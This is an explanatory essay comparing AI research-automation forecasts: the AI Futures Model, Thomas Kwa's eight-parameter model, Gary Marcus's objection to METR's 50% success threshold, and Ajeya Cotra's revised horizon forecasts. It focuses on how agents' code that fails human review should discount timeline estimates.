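| Speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Speedups reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. A company that still needed human engineers could hardly do without human researchers, so most of these dates also imply an automated coder by the end of 2027.

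As Lifland and colleagues describe them, none of these methods has a separate term for code that would fail review. Their most influential input is METR's estimate of the acceleration, so any error in it also affects their forecasts. That estimate is too high if the gap between test scores and acceptable work has grown. The method closest to daily work, which extrapolates reported speedups, gives the latest date, even though staff probably overstate their speedups. But Lifland and colleagues note that this method's assumption of steady exponential growth may be too conservative.

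The forecasts also depend on how recently the acceleration began. When Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later, because that implied slower growth in the speedup since then. If the overall speedup were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share of the gain would be a speedup of only 1.24, barely above the figure assumed for May.

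Zvi thinks the forecasters were right to shorten their timelines, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried about rapid progress, agrees that the debate needs much more and better concrete evidence.

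### Kwa's model without horizons

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has eight parameters instead of 33, and none of them is a time horizon. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his detailed results.

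The model follows the share f of research and development tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E½ / E)^v)

E is the effective compute of the best AI, E½ is the amount needed for AI to do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies their labor by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does. That is twofold when AI does half the tasks and a hundredfold when it does 99%. The extra labor speeds up improvements in algorithms, which raise E and automate more tasks.

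Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, going from 37.5% to 99% would take 5.7 years at the midpoint of Kwa's range for 1/v, and 3.0 or 8.4 years at the ends. Starting from 25% or 50% instead changes the result by only seven or eight months. This simplified calculation leaves out the feedback from automation and the slower growth in staff and computing power that Kwa expects after 2029. In his full analysis, the two parameters with the largest effect on the date were v and how quickly further improvements in algorithms become harder to find.

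Unmergeable code can lower two quantities in this model, f and v. If people have to redo some of an agent's work, AI has automated a smaller share of the tasks, so f starts lower. If agents' acceptable work improves more slowly than their general ability, v is lower too. Kwa suggests estimating v from repeated productivity trials, or from time horizons with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work. His values are currently educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours on the model.

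Kwa's date of 2032 is later than AI Futures' spring dates of 2028 and 2030 partly because the milestones differ. An automated coder only has to take over programming, while Kwa's 99% milestone covers all of AI research and development. He also made deliberately conservative assumptions. In his model, AI never automates every task, whereas the AI Futures Model lets it automate all coding. He left out superhuman research taste, which makes progress much faster in the later stages of the AI Futures Model, and he ruled out horizon growth that speeds up by itself. He says the setting for that kind of growth could move AI Futures' automated coder from 2028 to 2049, so he prefers to estimate AI's effect on real work directly.

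Some differences between Kwa's model and AI Futures' make his date later, but his model also lets computing power make up for a shortage of labor more easily, which makes the date earlier. He thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### Marcus and the 50% success rate

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to alarm about Claude Mythos Preview's place on METR's chart. He argues that the main problem with generative AI has been its unreliability, which a chart requiring only 50% success does not address. Mythos might have nearly exhausted METR's tasks at that level, but it would have plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%.

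Forecasters can use the horizon formula to estimate the delay this objection implies. The table assumes that METR's shared slope of 0.58 stays the same for later models and that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Success rate required | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times shorter | 10 months |
| 95% | 34 times shorter | 20 months |
| 99% | 240 times shorter | 32 months |

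Requiring a higher success rate applies another constant discount to the horizon, as long as the slope of the success curve does not change. AI Futures' horizon method already required 80% success, which answered part of Marcus's objection. The last two rows are much less certain, because even good models occasionally fail very easy tasks and the curve may never reach 99%. The delay would also be longer if newer models had flatter success curves, as OpenAI's records of delegated research tasks suggest.

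A 50% success rate is too low a standard for the automated-coder milestone. Researchers can discard an agent's failed attempts, but an automated coder would have no human engineers to catch its faults.

Marcus also objects to extending exponential trends. A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling until college, and AI may run short of energy, chips, or problems whose answers a program can check. The trend has already lasted more than 14 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so a few more would be unsurprising, but meeting Kokotajlo's April requirement would take almost 11. The models only partly address this objection. Kwa's model assumes that growth in computing power will slow after 2029, and the AI Futures Model accounts for trends in computing power and staff.

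### Cotra's forecast and the opposite mistake

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The forecast already allowed for faster growth, but it soon looked too low. By 5 March, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. At that time, METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

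Cotra's new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Growing that much from 12 hours in February takes about three doublings in about ten months, or roughly one every three months. METR's TH1.1 suite could not reliably measure a horizon that long.

Her experience is a reason not to lower a forecast just because a trend looks too fast. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that AI experts made the same mistake, and that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, made it to a greater degree. Todd had made it too. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

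But Cotra was forecasting METR's test-based horizon. Her error shows that agents improved faster than she expected on that measure, but it doesn't show that maintainers accepted more of their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

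Cotra also doubts that the horizon needs to be as long as a year. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller tasks. If agents could split up any large project, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for them to keep making progress on it. In the illustration above, going from 16 to 80 hours takes about nine months, compared with 28 months to reach a one-year horizon.

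She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole plan might take two months. Unmergeable code would make it harder, since an agent that picks up another's work depends on clear interfaces and accurate documentation, and tests often miss problems with both. A forecaster who lowers the required horizon because projects can be divided may therefore need a larger discount for code quality.

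### Forecasts before and after METR's reviews

METR's *Notes* page dates the maintainers' blind review to 10 March 2026. Kwa's model had come out a month earlier and Cotra's revision five days earlier, so neither could account for it. AI Futures' April update came three weeks after the review and moved its forecast dates earlier. AI Futures attributed the change to METR's new suite and newly tested models, the popularity of coding agents and the views of some AI company researchers, but did not mention the review.

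The August update didn't cite METR's reviews among the weaknesses of time horizons either. It did draw on evidence from real work, using METR's productivity trial to set a lower bound on today's speedup. None of these forecasters appears to have publicly pushed back a forecast date because of the reviews.

A forecaster who believed the discount was constant could reasonably have left the dates alone. At a four-month doubling time, even the full sevenfold discount adds only 11 months, and a required horizon of several years may already have covered it. But Kokotajlo cut that requirement to a third of its earlier length without explaining how much it still allowed for unmergeable code. A forecaster who took the reviews as evidence of a growing gap would have needed a longer doubling time for useful work, but in April both Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened theirs.
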